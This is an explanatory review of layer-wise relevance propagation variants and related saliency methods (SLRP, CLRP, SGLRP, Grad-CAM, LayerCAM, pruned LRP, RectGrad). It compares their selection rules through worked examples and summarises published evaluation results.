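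### What if a class-insensitive method wins the test?

Gu and colleagues tested CLRP on the 50,000 validation images of ImageNet. They made a heatmap for the correct class, found its most relevant pixel, and covered a 9 by 9 patch there with the average colours of the dataset. The table shows the average drop in the class neuron's activation:

| Method | AlexNet | VGG-16 |
|---|---|---|
| Random position | 0.077 | 0.081 |
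| LRP | 0.162 | 0.371 |
| Gradient | 0.172 | 0.376 |
| CLRP, other classes | 0.209 | 0.384 |
| CLRP, reversed weights | 0.203 | 0.391 |
| Guided backpropagation | 0.184 | 0.448 |

CLRP did better than LRP on both networks, but on VGG-16 the gain was only 0.013 to 0.020, and guided backpropagation was well ahead. Gu and colleagues count guided backpropagation among the methods that do not discriminate between classes, so its win shows that this test can't establish whether a heatmap is class-discriminative. As in the localisation tests on ImageNet's single-object photographs, a method can do well by marking whatever stands out. The small gain of CLRP over LRP is therefore weak evidence that CLRP discriminates between classes, as it was designed to do.

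Their version of the pointing game gave a similar result. They kept only the pixels with the highest relevance, up to a chosen percentage of the total relevance, and counted a hit if these pixels lay inside the object's bounding box. Both versions of CLRP beat LRP at every percentage, but guided backpropagation was better on VGG-16 when few pixels remained.

Williamson, Ji and Dwyer (2025) suggest in *CASE* that class-insensitive methods can win such tests because covering a region that supports several classes may lower the network's confidence more than covering the region that distinguishes one class from another. Their method removes the part of a class's gradient that is shared with the classes most often confused with that class. On VGG-19, covering the 5% of pixels that their method ranked highest lowered confidence by 0.132 on average. The drop was 0.154 for LayerCAM, a relative of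 Grad-CAM, even though LayerCAM's heatmaps for the two most probable classes failed the paper's test of distinctness.

Iwana and colleagues used a more suitable test as well. On VGG-16, they covered patches of 1 to 9 pixels across, first for the correct class and then for the second most probable class. The second class often belongs to a less prominent object, so marking whatever stands out no longer helps. They compared SGLRP with LRP, CLRP and Guided Grad-CAM, which combines guided backpropagation with Grad-CAM:

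| Target | Result |
|---|---|
| Correct class | SGLRP lowered the probability more than LRP and CLRP at every patch size, but Guided Grad-CAM did slightly better from 5 pixels upwards |
| Second most probable class | SGLRP was best at every patch size, and Guided Grad-CAM did worse than CLRP |

Covering the pixel that LRP ranked highest for the second class raised that class's probability, presumably because LRP had marked the main object, which belongs to a different class. This is much better evidence for contrastive methods than the first test, although covering one small patch checks only the top of the ranking.

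SGLRP also beat the other forms of LRP in the pointing game, and it overtook Guided Grad-CAM once the heatmaps kept at least 67% of their positive pixels. Iwana and colleagues describe the score as the share of the kept pixels that are inside the object's box. A random heatmap's score should then roughly equal the share of the image that the box covers, but theirs scored almost zero. They probably counted a hit only if all the kept pixels were inside the box, as Gu and colleagues did.

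### Explaining the score or the probability

Wang and Wang tested weighted subtraction with Grad-CAM on photographs of 200 bird species. They took images for which the second most probable class had a probability above 0.1, and blurred everything except the regions with positive values for one class. They then measured that class's probability relative to the other of the top two. Eriksson, Israelsson and Kallhauge (2025), in *Reproducibility review of "Why Not Other Classes?"*, repeated the experiment with their own code:

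| Study and class | Intact image | Ordinary Grad-CAM | Weighted subtraction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wang and Wang, top class | 0.710 | 0.752 | 0.845 |
| Wang and Wang, second class | 0.290 | 0.406 | 0.776 |
| Eriksson and colleagues, top class | 0.712 | 0.747 | 0.858 |
| Eriksson and colleagues, second class | 0.288 | 0.461 | 0.759 |

In both studies, the regions from weighted subtraction were enough to make the second class the clear top prediction. Eriksson and colleagues could not reproduce the look of the published heatmaps. Theirs had much larger negative areas, perhaps because the original paper did not describe how its heatmaps were drawn.

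The measure favours weighted subtraction because the measure depends only on how two classes compare, which is what the subtraction is meant to explain. In another experiment, Wang and Wang changed the pixels slightly in the direction each explanation indicated. Weighted subtraction raised the probability and the accuracy most, whereas the ordinary gradient mainly raised the score. Eriksson and colleagues also confirmed this. Wang and Wang conclude that explanations of the score are better at locating objects and explanations of the probability are better at contrasting classes.

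They also found that subtracting the plain average of the other 199 classes left Grad-CAM's heatmaps almost unchanged, because positive and negative values cancelled in the average. This objection does not apply to CLRP, because heatmaps from the z+-rule have no negative values to cancel and their average is therefore as strong as the target's heatmap.

Heatmaps for different classes can look alike even when the explanation method is not at fault. Williamson and colleagues compared the top 5% of pixels for the two most probable classes, and a method passed if the typical overlap was below 50%. Grad-CAM failed on three of four networks, although it does not use the z+-rule. On the fourth, DenseNet-201, it passed with the last convolutional layer but failed with the normalisation layer that follows. The two most probable classes are often close relatives, such as two species of shark, and a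 network may well recognise both by the same fins. Similar heatmaps for unrelated classes, like the zebra and the elephant, are clearer evidence that the method is at fault.

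## How does selective layer-wise relevance propagation (SLRP) choose what to pass back?

SLRP uses gradients to decide which neurons may receive relevance. Yeon-Jee Jung, Seung-Ho Han and Ho-Jin Choi presented it in two papers in 2021. *Explaining CNN and RNN Using Selective Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation*, in IEEE Access, covers images and text, while *SLRP*, in Electronics Letters, covers only images. The researchers wanted heatmaps that were less noisy than those of ordinary LRP and changed with the class. They also wanted the heatmaps to keep the whole object, since CLRP and SGLRP can erase parts of it when they subtract the relevance of other classes.

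### The selection step

According to Gupta's *Project Notes*, a student's summaries of research papers, the method in the Electronics Letters paper passes an activation only if its gradient for the target class is positive. A positive gradient means that raising the activation slightly would raise the output for that class. SLRP then weights the remaining activations by the size of their gradients.

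Xiao and Duan (2025), in *An explainable multi-task deep learning framework for crash severity prediction*, cite the IEEE Access paper and describe a simpler version. Their formula uses the activation, the connection's weight and a switch, which is 1 if the activation's gradient is positive and 0 otherwise. It keeps only positive values. They do not mention weighting by the size of the gradient. A z+-rule with a switch sᵢ for each lower neuron would fit their description:

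Rᵢ←ₖ = sᵢzᵢₖ⁺ / Σⱼ sⱼzⱼₖ⁺ · Rₖ

This formula is a reconstruction, and the switch may not belong in the denominator. If it does, the unblocked neurons share all of Rₖ, unless all of neuron k's positive inputs are blocked, in which case its relevance cannot be passed back. Without the switch in the denominator, the blocked neurons' shares are lost and the total relevance shrinks from layer to layer.

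The two descriptions may differ because the papers themselves differ or because one description is incomplete. It is also unclear where SLRP takes the gradient. Xiao and Duan index the switch by layer, which suggests that selection happens in every layer. Gupta does not name a layer, but his glossary includes global average pooling, which reduces each feature map to its mean. SLRP might therefore use one average gradient per feature map, as Grad-CAM does.

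### How the gradient brings the class back in

Under the z+-rule, the choice of class affects only the starting relevance, and repeated mixing then hides most of its effect. A gradient depends on the class in every layer, so it can exclude a neuron that the z+-rule would include.

Suppose a small network detects stripes with an activation of 2 and a trunk with an activation of 1. An "animal" neuron adds the two activations and gets 3. An "elephant" neuron doubles the trunk's activation and gets 2. The zebra score is the animal neuron's activation minus the elephant neuron's, which is 1.

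| | Stripes | Trunk | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| z+-rule | 0.67 | 0.33 | 1 |
| Gradient of the zebra score | 1 | −1 | |
| Selection, blocked share lost | 0.67 | 0 | 0.67 |
| Selection, blocked share passed to the stripes | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| LRP-0 | 2 | −1 | 1 |

The z+-rule assigns relevance for "zebra" to the trunk because the trunk helps to activate the animal neuron. But the trunk lowers the zebra score through the elephant neuron twice as much as it raises it through the animal neuron, so its gradient is negative and SLRP removes its relevance.

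Selection matters only in the lower layers, where a neuron can affect the score through several paths. In the layer directly below the score, a neuron's gradient is its weight, and the z+-rule already excludes negative weights, so selection makes no difference there.

A feature can have a positive gradient without belonging to the target object. If the elephant score were the sum of the two upper neurons, it would be 5, and the z+-rule would give 2 to the stripes and 3 to the trunk. Both gradients would be positive, at 1 and 3, so the stripes would stay in the elephant's heatmap. Multiplying each relevance by its gradient would help here, because it gives 2 and 9, which raises the trunk's share from 60% to 82%.

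Selection could also preserve parts of the object that subtraction removes, such as the zebra's legs in the SGLRP example. SLRP would keep the legs if their gradient for the zebra score is positive.

This works only if SLRP uses the score before softmax, however. Suppose that "zebra", "horse" and "elephant" have probabilities of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1, and that the legs' gradients for the three scores are 1, 3 and 1. The gradient for the probability of "zebra" is then

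0.7 · (1 − (0.7·1 + 0.2·3 + 0.1·1)) = −0.28

because stronger evidence of legs would help "horse" more. Selection by this gradient would remove the legs after all. Xiao and Duan refer only to the gradient of the target class output, which could mean either the score or the probability.

### What happens to evidence against the class

Three neurons are enough to show what selection discards. This illustration is not the formula of Jung, Han and Choi. The neurons feed the score directly and there is no bias, so the products of activation and gradient add up to the score:

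| | Neuron 1 | Neuron 2 | Neuron 3 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Activation | 2 | 1 | 3 | |
| Gradient | 0.5 | −1 | 0.2 | |
| Activation times gradient | 1.0 | −1.0 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| Positive products only | 1.0 | 0 | 0.6 | 1.6 |
| Positive products, rescaled | 0.375 | 0 | 0.225 | 0.6 |
| Selected activations without weighting, rescaled | 0.24 | 0 | 0.36 | 0.6 |

The positive products alone add up to 1.6, but the score is 0.6. Relevance is therefore conserved only if the program multiplies the remaining values by 0.6/1.6, or 0.375.

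Rescaling restores the total but not the evidence that selection removed. Neuron 2 cancels 1.0 of the 1.6 in favour of the class, yet after selection it appears to have played no part. If the activations were instead 0.75, 0 and 1.125, the products would be 0.375, 0 and 0.225. The score and the rescaled relevance would be the same as before, although nothing would now count against the class. A user could not tell whether the evidence for the class was strong but partly cancelled by strong evidence against it, or weak and unopposed.

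The last row shows why the connection weights matter. If SLRP divided relevance by activation alone, neuron 3 would rank above neuron 1, although neuron 3 contributes less to the score. A rule that also uses the weights, as Xiao and Duan describe, would avoid this.

Like SLRP, *Illuminating Salient Contributions in Neuron Activation with Attribution Equilibrium* (2022) starts from gradient-derived contribution maps, but it defines evidence as the gap between positive and negative influences and keeps both during propagation. This is more useful than a heatmap of supporting evidence alone for users who want to know why a classifier was unsure. SLRP users could make a second heatmap for the rival class, but evidence against one class is not always evidence for another.

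### Selection in a recurrent network

After ReLU, activations are never negative, so a positive gradient at an active neuron means that the product of activation and gradient is also positive. In an LSTM, candidate values and states can be negative, and so can the numbers in a word's embedding. A value of −0.8 with a gradient of −0.5 contributes 0.4 to the class, but a test for positive gradients would block it.

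The products of gates and signals cause a further problem. Suppose that an input gate of 0.5 multiplies a candidate of −0.8 to give −0.4, and that the class score has a gradient of −1 with respect to this product:

| | Value | Gradient | Value times gradient | Passes the gradient test? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Input gate | 0.5 | 0.8 | 0.4 | Yes |
| Candidate | −0.8 | −0.5 | 0.4 | No |

The test would pass relevance to the gate and withhold it from the signal. LRP-all, the best-supported rule for standard LSTMs, does the opposite. If the test used the sign of the value times the gradient, both the gate and the signal would pass, and a separate rule could then divide the relevance between them. Jung, Han and Choi must have handled such products if they applied SLRP to gated networks, but Gupta's summary covers only the image paper and Xiao and Duan's network is not recurrent, so neither source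 explains how.

Weighting by gradient size could also give early words too little weight, because gradients often shrink as they pass back through time. If the gradient halved at each step, a word ten steps back would have less than 0.1% of the last word's weight. A switch that depends only on the sign would avoid this problem.

Losing negative evidence also matters for text. Arras and colleagues studied phrases like "not good", in which the positive word had negative relevance for the negative class. If selection removed that value, as intended, the explanation would keep the negation but lose the word it negates.

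### The original experiments

Jung, Han and Choi compared SLRP with LRP, CLRP and SGLRP. According to Gupta, the image experiments used VGG-16 and ImageNet 2012 validation photographs. SLRP's heatmaps were less noisy and more focused on the target class than LRP's, and they kept more of the object than CLRP's and SGLRP's.

Much of this evidence consists of example images. CLRP and SGLRP do poorly on one set, and LRP does poorly on another. These examples can show that SLRP avoids particular failures of the other methods, but not how often it does so or whether it fails on other images.

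The Electronics Letters paper also measures the average change in the target class's probability. Gupta reports that SLRP located important areas better, but gives no figures and does not describe how the experiment changed the images. Whether the target was always the correct class also matters, because class-insensitive methods can do well on a test that targets only correct classes.

### Grad-CAM and LayerCAM

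Like SLRP, Grad-CAM combines activations with gradients. It averages the gradient over each feature map of the last convolutional layer, multiplies the map by this average, adds up the results and sets negative totals to zero, as *White Box Methods for Explanations of Convolutional Neural Networks in Image Classification* (2021) describes. In the three-neuron example, if each neuron were the same position in a different feature map and its gradient were that map's average, Grad-CAM would give the position 1.0 − 1.0 + 0.6 = 0.6. SLRP's selection gives 1.6 because it removes negative evidence before the sum, whereas Grad-CAM includes it.

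LayerCAM is closer to SLRP because it gives every position its own weight, which is the gradient if it is positive and zero otherwise. Suppose a feature map has activations of 4 and 1 at two positions, with gradients of −0.2 and 0.6. The average gradient is 0.2, so Grad-CAM gives the positions values of 0.8 and 0.2, and the first is higher even though its gradient is negative. LayerCAM gives them values of 0 and 0.6.

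Qiu, Jin and Zhang (2023), in *Empowering CAM-Based Methods with Capability to Generate Fine-Grained and High-Faithfulness Explanations*, measured how much this matters in lower layers. For 2,000 ImageNet images, they kept the half of the pixels that each method ranked highest, blurred the rest and recorded the percentage drop in the class's probability, counting any rise as zero. A smaller drop is better. The results for VGG-16 with batch normalisation were:

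| Method | Fourth pooling layer | Third pooling layer | Second pooling layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | 44.5 | 72.9 | 83.8 |
| Score-CAM | 32.6 | 51.2 | 57.1 |
| LayerCAM | 24.3 | 27.3 | 30.8 |
| FG-Grad-CAM | 18.7 | 19.6 | 19.7 |

LayerCAM's results support selecting by positive gradients at each position. They also suggest that a version of SLRP based on average gradients would perform much worse in the lower layers. But LayerCAM still gets worse further from the output, which Qiu and colleagues attribute to shattered gradients.

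FG-Grad-CAM, their own method, uses gradients only once. It multiplies the feature maps of the last convolutional layer by Grad-CAM's weights and passes the results down with the z+-rule. Its scores hardly change with depth. If SLRP repeats its selection in every layer, it has to rely on gradients in layers where they are noisier, and a gradient with the wrong sign blocks a neuron completely.

### Relevance-CAM

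Lee, Kim and colleagues (2021), in *Relevance-CAM*, avoid gradients for this reason. They also object that Grad-CAM's weights measure how sensitive the score is to a feature map, when the question is how much the map contributes. Relevance-CAM starts with CLRP's positive relevance for the target class and negative relevance for the others. It passes this down to a chosen layer with the z+-rule and gives each feature map k a weight equal to its total relevance:

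αₖ = Σ Rₖ(x, y)

where the sum covers all positions (x, y). The heatmap is the sum of the feature maps multiplied by these weights. Relevance thus chooses the feature maps, and their activations determine where the heatmap is bright. In SLRP, gradients do the choosing and relevance forms the heatmap.

Lee and colleagues also kept the top half of the pixels in 2,000 ImageNet images that the network had classified correctly. The average drops were:

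| Method | ResNet-50, intermediate layer | ResNet-50, last layer | VGG-16, intermediate layer | VGG-16, last layer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | 74.9 | 23.1 | 85.4 | 23.2 |
| Score-CAM | 56.6 | 21.9 | 76.1 | 21.2 |
| Relevance-CAM | 39.0 | 21.5 | 72.3 | 22.4 |

Gradients did almost as well as relevance in the last convolutional layer, but Relevance-CAM was much better in ResNet-50's intermediate layer. In the group of layers between the two in the table, Lee and colleagues found gradient weights that were noisier and more even across feature maps than in the last group. In a localisation test on the same network, Relevance-CAM's overlap with the object's box was 0.30 in the first group of layers, compared with 0.12 for Grad-CAM. Both scored 0.34 in the last group.

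Noisy gradients are only part of the problem, because Score-CAM, which does not use gradients, also did poorly in the intermediate layers. Even Relevance-CAM did poorly there on VGG-16. All three methods give each feature map a single weight, although in lower layers the same map can respond to both the target object and its surroundings. LayerCAM's better results in the experiment by Qiu and colleagues also suggest this cause.

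### The nearest thing to an independent test

Qiu and colleagues also compared FG-Grad-CAM with LRP, CLRP and SGLRP at the pixel level. They did not include SLRP, but their results relate to its two main ideas: that subtraction removes too much of the object, and that combining gradients with relevance can work better.

| Method | Average drop (lower is better) | Insertion (higher is better) | Deletion (lower is better) | Share inside the box |
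|---|---|---|---|---|
| LRP | 25.5 | 0.553 | 0.100 | 0.484 |
| CLRP | 30.6 | 0.567 | 0.192 | 0.595 |
| SGLRP | 40.6 | 0.517 | 0.223 | 0.521 |
| FG-Grad-CAM | 16.8 | 0.608 | 0.087 | 0.495 |
| FG-Grad-CAM, denoised | 16.1 | 0.614 | 0.113 | 0.655 |

The last column comes from 500 images, each with one labelled box covering at most half the picture. CLRP and SGLRP placed more of their relevance inside the box than LRP did, but they did worse on deletion. Qiu and colleagues conclude that both methods mark some parts of the object and discard others that the network needs. CLRP's scores fit this explanation well. The pixels it ranks highest are enough for the network to recognise the object, so it does slightly better than LRP on insertion. When these pixels are deleted, the network can still use the parts CLRP left out, so the probability falls slowly.

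The average drop is less fair to the contrastive methods. If fewer than half of the pixels had positive relevance, Qiu and colleagues kept only those, so a method that marked a small area was scored on less of the image. CLRP and SGLRP also did poorly on the deletion test, which does not have this problem.

FG-Grad-CAM's results show that gradients and relevance can work well together, at least on this network, but not that SLRP works well. FG-Grad-CAM lets negative values pass down from the last convolutional layer and removes them only after adding up the maps, whereas SLRP discards them during selection. The denoised version of FG-Grad-CAM also simplifies the top-layer maps before passing them down, which accounts for most of its advantage in localisation.

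### Later use of SLRP

KAIST, the South Korean university where Choi works, lists 20 citations of *Explaining CNN and RNN Using Selective Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation* in Web of Science and 7 in Scopus. No independent test of SLRP's faithfulness was found. The only later application found was by Xiao and Duan, who used it on a network that predicts deaths, injuries and property damage from records of 9,957 road crashes in China's Shaanxi province.

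They compared SLRP's most important factors with those from three other methods, including SHAP, which divides a prediction among the inputs using Shapley values from game theory. For fatal crashes, the two lists were:

| Rank | SLRP | SHAP |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Bad road | High blood alcohol |
| 2 | Night | Abnormal driving |
| 3 | Wet road | No safety device |
| 4 | Straight road | Night |
| 5 | No alcohol | Normal road hazard level |

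Only night-time has the same value in both lists, and blood alcohol appears in both with opposite values. Xiao and Duan judge SHAP the most effective of the four methods, but they did not test whether changing the listed factors would change the network's predictions. The lists may also describe different things. SLRP's five factors for deaths also appear, in a different order, in the paper's explanation of one crash, and the same is true for injuries, whereas SHAP's ranking combines values from all the records.

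*EventRPG* (2024) uses the initials SLRP for a different method, one for spiking neural networks, whose neurons communicate in brief pulses. It reports that this method's heatmaps focus more on the labelled object than Grad-CAM's do, but that result is not evidence about the method of Jung, Han and Choi.

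## What other ways are there to pass relevance through fewer neurons?

SLRP uses gradients to choose neurons, but other methods can use contributions from the forward pass or relevance values. Methods also differ in what they do with the relevance they take away from the neurons they don't choose. Some researchers remove the largest values instead of the smallest.

### Following the largest contribution

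Huber and colleagues wanted to explain game-playing programs to people with no background in machine learning. The programs are deep Q-networks, which take the pixels of an Atari game as input and estimate the long-term reward of each possible action. LRP can explain the estimate for one action just as it explains a class score.

Their argmax rule applies between convolutional layers. Each neuron sends all its relevance to the input with the largest contribution:

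Rᵢ←ₖ = Rₖ if zᵢₖ is the largest contribution to neuron k, and 0 otherwise

The contributions in the worked example are 2, −2 and 1, so the messages are 1, 0 and 0. The z+-rule would give 2/3, 0 and 1/3. Relevance is conserved because the only non-zero message equals the neuron's whole relevance. The heatmap doesn't shrink to a single path because relevance starts from many neurons in the last convolutional layer, and each can pass its relevance to a different input.

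Mopuri and co-workers had already traced the largest contributors through convolutional layers, but recorded only these neurons' positions. Huber and colleagues added relevance values. They use the z+-rule in the fully connected layers and at the pixels, where the argmax rule would leave only a few isolated dots. This arrangement is almost the reverse of the usual composite for image classifiers, which keeps negative contributions in the fully connected layers to separate the classes.

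Some of Huber and colleagues' networks end in two branches. One estimates the value of the current game state, and the other estimates how much better or worse each action is than the average action. Their sum is the estimate for the action, and the method divides relevance between them in proportion to their positive parts. If the state is worth 50 and the chosen action adds 0.5, about 99% of the relevance goes to the state branch and 1% to the action branch. Huber and colleagues therefore show the relevance from each branch in a different colour.

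Their reason for selecting comes from Miller's review of how people explain things to one another. People usually prefer an explanation that picks out specific causes to one that lists every cause. This is a good argument that selective heatmaps are clear, but not that they are faithful, because a network may have relied on many causes even if people prefer to hear about one.

### Frames from three games

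The evidence in the 2019 paper consists of example frames, which Huber and colleagues compared by eye:

| Game | z+-rule | Argmax rule |
|---|---|---|
| Enduro, a car race | The cars and the edge of the road | Only the cars in front of the player |
| Space Invaders | Most of the aliens and all the obstacles | The aliens on the edge of the formation, which the player can hit |
| Ms. Pac-Man | A large part of the maze | The area around the player |

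The argmax heatmaps are clearly more selective. For Space Invaders, Huber and colleagues infer that the program ignores the obstacles, and they suggest that a good strategy may not need them. The frame doesn't establish that the program ignores them, because the z+-rule marked every obstacle, and the argmax rule would leave out an obstacle that was always the second-largest contributor. Removing the obstacles from the picture and measuring the change in the estimates would have tested this directly.

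### Why not threshold the finished heatmap?

A simpler way to get a selective heatmap is to use the z+-rule throughout and show only the highest values. Huber and colleagues acknowledge that this can have a similar effect. When they kept the top 42 values for Space Invaders, the result resembled the argmax heatmap. With the same threshold, the heatmap for Ms. Pac-Man no longer marked the player's position.

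They conclude that a threshold would need tuning for each game, while the argmax rule has nothing to tune. They also object that deleting values breaks conservation, so the strength of a heatmap no longer reflects the size of the network's estimate. Rescaling the remaining values to the original total would easily fix this. The need for tuning is a more serious problem, although a threshold that keeps a fixed share of the relevance, instead of a fixed number of pixels, might adapt better to different games.

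The two approaches can also select different pixels. Suppose that three neurons each have a relevance of 1. Each has an input of its own that contributes 0.6, and all three share another input that contributes 0.4 to each of them:

| | Own input of neuron 1 | Own input of neuron 2 | Own input of neuron 3 | Shared input |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| z+-rule | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 1.2 |
| z+-rule, highest value only | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1.2 |
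| Argmax rule | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

The shared input matters most overall, but the argmax rule assigns it no relevance because it is never the largest contributor to any one neuron. A threshold on the finished heatmap keeps it, because the threshold is applied after all the messages are summed.

### A user study with Pac-Man

Huber, Weitz and colleagues (2021), in *Local and global explanations of agent behavior*, tested the argmax heatmaps in two ways. They first ran the weight-randomisation test on 1,000 Pac-Man states. The heatmaps changed, so they depend on what the network learned, but they depend too little on the fully connected layers. They conclude that the heatmaps are not class-discriminative, meaning that they may look much the same for different actions. One would expect this when the fully connected layers use the z+-rule.

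They then recruited 133 people online and showed them short videos of three Pac-Man programs with different goals. One program, for example, had received rewards only for eating power pills. Some participants saw randomly chosen scenes, while others saw varied scenes in which the choice of action mattered a great deal. Half of each group also saw argmax heatmaps in green over the game. The participants had to choose the better player in three pairs and pick the objects that mattered most to each program:

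| Scenes | Heatmaps | Better player chosen | Score for picking objects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | No | 54% | 1.50 |
| Random | Yes | 65% | 0.73 |
| Important | No | 70% | 2.50 |
| Important | Yes | 71% | 2.55 |

Choosing important scenes helped much more than adding heatmaps. None of the improvements from heatmaps was statistically significant at the 0.05 level. The closest were in choosing the better player from random scenes (p = 0.062) and in describing each program's strategy in writing after seeing important scenes (p = 0.088). With random scenes, participants who saw heatmaps did worse at picking objects. Heatmaps also did not make participants more satisfied with the videos.

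Fewer than a third of the participants' explanations of their answers mentioned the heatmaps. Some people in pilot studies misread them, assuming that widely spread attention meant a program was good, when it had not yet learned what to look at. In a shorter account of the study, also called *Local and Global Explanations of Agent Behavior*, Huber, Weitz and colleagues add that heatmaps are harder to use for games than for photographs, because a viewer has to work out both what the marked region contains and how it affects the program's long-term strategy.

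The study doesn't show whether selection helps, because none of its participants saw ordinary z+ heatmaps. *Evaluating Saliency Map Explanations for Convolutional Neural Networks* (Alqaraawi, Schuessler and colleagues, 2020) found that ordinary LRP heatmaps helped people learn which image features a classifier responds to, but helped them very little to predict its output for new images.

User studies also can't establish faithfulness. Huber, Limmer and André (2021), in *Benchmarking Perturbation-based Saliency Maps for Explaining Atari Agents*, warn that such studies may measure only how convincing heatmaps look. Their benchmark starts with a hidden game screen, uncovers the most relevant pixels first, and measures how quickly the network's estimate recovers. It tests five methods that work by altering the input, but doesn't test the argmax rule.

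### Pruning a share of the relevance

Pruned LRP is less drastic than the argmax rule. Yanez Sarmiento, Witzke and colleagues (2024), in *Sparse Explanations of Neural Networks Using Pruned Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation*, remove the least relevant neurons in each layer before passing relevance further down:

1. Pass relevance to the next lower layer in the ordinary way.
2. Sort the neurons in that layer by relevance.
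3. Remove neurons from the bottom of the list until they account for a chosen share p of the layer's relevance.
4. Give the removed relevance to the remaining neurons, and continue from there.

Suppose five neurons have relevance values of 5, 3, 1, 0.6 and 0.4, and p is 10%. The two smallest values add to 1, which is 10% of the total, so the method removes both neurons. It treats positive and negative relevance separately, so it can keep strong evidence against the class. It does not prune at the pixels, where pruning would amount to thresholding the finished heatmap.

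There are two ways to redistribute the removed relevance. PLRP-λ multiplies all the remaining values by the same factor, here 10/9, which gives 5.56, 3.33 and 1.11. This spreads the removed relevance over every remaining neuron in the layer, so relevance from one corner of a photograph can end up in another. PLRP-M instead sets the activations of the removed neurons to zero and applies the propagation rule again, so relevance taken from a neuron goes only to other inputs of the same upper neurons.

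PLRP-M has a different weakness in that it can reverse signs. Suppose a neuron with a relevance of 1 receives contributions of 2, −2.5 and 1, which add up to 0.5. LRP-0 sends messages of 4, −5 and 2. If pruning removes the third input, the remaining contributions add up to −0.5 and the messages become −4 and 5. Evidence for the class now looks like evidence against it, although the total is still 1. PLRP-λ avoids such reversals because it multiplies by a positive number.

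Yanez Sarmiento and colleagues tested both versions on VGG-16 and ResNet-50, with a composite as the unpruned baseline. They raised p from 0 to 95% in steps of five percentage points and plotted the results as curves:

| Property | Result of pruning |
|---|---|
| Sparseness | Rose steeply, even with p below 20% |
| Share of relevance inside the object | Rose at first, then fell at high values of p |
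| Stability under small changes to the image | Always better with PLRP-λ, and worse with PLRP-M at only a few settings |
| Faithfulness in a deletion test | Slightly worse, except for PLRP-M with p below 30% |

PLRP-λ gave sparser heatmaps and placed more relevance inside the object, while PLRP-M stayed closer to the baseline on faithfulness. With p at 15%, deleting the highest-ranked pixels lowered the class score about as quickly as with ordinary LRP. The results differed later in the test, when less relevant pixels were deleted. This difference matters little if the user only wants to know the main causes. The stability result is weaker than the others because it comes from only ten images.

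The gain in localisation is partly automatic. If most of the relevance already lies on the object, removing small values and enlarging the rest will usually raise the object's share, as squaring the values does. The experiments compare pruned LRP with unpruned LRP but not with a thresholded version of the finished heatmap, so they don't measure how much pruning at each layer adds over thresholding once at the end.

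An example from genetics suggests that pruning adds something beyond a simple threshold. Yanez Sarmiento and colleagues trained small convolutional networks on artificial DNA sequences of 250 letters containing known patterns. Pruning again made the explanations sparser and moved relevance onto the patterns. With p at 25%, PLRP-λ kept some pattern letters that had less relevance than the noise elsewhere. A simple threshold would have removed those letters first. The researchers did not test faithfulness on the sequences, because a slight change to a DNA letter has no clear meaning.

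The best value of p may differ between inputs. Yanez Sarmiento and colleagues therefore also tried automatically stopping the pruning in each layer once it added too little sparseness for the relevance it removed. The user still has to choose this minimum gain.

### Thresholding the gradient in every layer

Rectified Gradient (RectGrad) applies a similar idea to gradients. *Why are Saliency Maps Noisy?* (Kim, Seo and colleagues, 2019) argues that gradient heatmaps are noisy because networks do not filter out irrelevant features during the forward pass. A patch of background can activate a ReLU neuron and so receive a gradient, even if the patch hardly affects the decision.

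To test this, Kim and colleagues trained a network on CIFAR-10 images whose top left corners were all covered with the same patch of random noise. The patch contains no information about the class, yet the gradient was clearly non-zero there. In a separate experiment on 100 images, blanking out the network's activations for the object affected the decision much more than blanking out those for the background, although both kinds seemed to pass through the network about equally often. This is good evidence that irrelevant features contribute to the noise. It doesn't rule out shattered gradients as another cause, and Kim and colleagues note that some of the noise may correspond to relevant features.

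RectGrad multiplies each neuron's activation by the gradient that reaches it from above, and passes the gradient on only if the product exceeds a threshold. The threshold is a percentile of the products in each layer, so at the 98th percentile only about 2% of the neurons pass anything on. Kim and colleagues explain the choice of criterion with four neurons that feed a score directly:

| | Neuron 1 | Neuron 2 | Neuron 3 | Neuron 4 |
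|---|---|---|---|---|
| Activation | 3 | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| Gradient | 1 | 10 | −100 | 1,000 |
| Activation times gradient | 3 | 20 | −100 | 0 |

RectGrad selects neuron 2 because Kim and colleagues want the neurons that do most to raise the class score. Choosing the largest activation would select neuron 1, which contributes little, and choosing the largest gradient would select neuron 4, which is inactive and contributes nothing. Neuron 3 has the largest product of activation and gradient, ignoring sign, but it lowers the score. The heatmap therefore doesn't show the effect of neuron 3, which has five times as much influence as neuron 2 in the opposite direction.

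The threshold has to be high to make a difference. Most activations in a ReLU network are zero, so heatmaps hardly changed between the 20th and 80th percentiles and resembled guided backpropagation multiplied by the input. For a photograph of a butterfly, thresholds between the 80th and 90th percentiles left the butterfly and some nearby flowers or grass highlighted, and thresholds above the 95th left mainly the spots on its wings.

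Kim and colleagues also argue against thresholding only at the end, because noise that is weak in the upper layers grows as the gradient passes down and can be as strong as the signal by the time it reaches the pixels. When they applied a final threshold to the competing methods to make the heatmaps about equally sparse, RectGrad still placed less attribution on the background.

They then ran the "remove and retrain" test on CIFAR-10, along with a "keep and retrain" test that replaces the least relevant pixels instead. Lower scores are better in both:

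| Method | Remove and retrain | Keep and retrain |
|---|---|---|
| RectGrad | 0.539 | 0.338 |
| DeepLIFT | 0.552 | 0.393 |
| Gradient times input | 0.541 | 0.418 |
| Guided backpropagation | 0.550 | 0.427 |
| Random order | 0.556 | 0.444 |
| Gradient | 0.557 | 0.446 |

RectGrad was clearly best at identifying pixels that a network can do without, but its lead in the removal test was only 0.002, and the earlier objection to retraining applies to both tests. The evidence that RectGrad is class-discriminative is also indirect. Kim and colleagues altered images slightly so that the network changed its prediction, and the heatmaps usually changed too. But the alterations also change the activations, so this test is easier to pass than one that compares heatmaps for two classes on the same photograph.

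The last step of RectGrad multiplies the result by the pixel values, so a pixel with a value of zero gets no relevance, however important it is. *Input Bias in Rectified Gradients and Modified Saliency Maps* (2020) shows this bias in photographs of great grey owls and proposes leaving out the multiplication, which is not needed to reduce the noise.

### When the largest values are removed

Tjoa, Guo and colleagues (2019), in *Enhancing the Extraction of Interpretable Information for Ischemic Stroke Imaging*, treated the highest values as noise instead of the lowest. They used LRP on a network that outlines stroke damage in brain scans, trained on data from 43 patients. A few extremely high values in the heatmaps obscured everything else, so the team filtered out the highest values in each layer during the backward pass.

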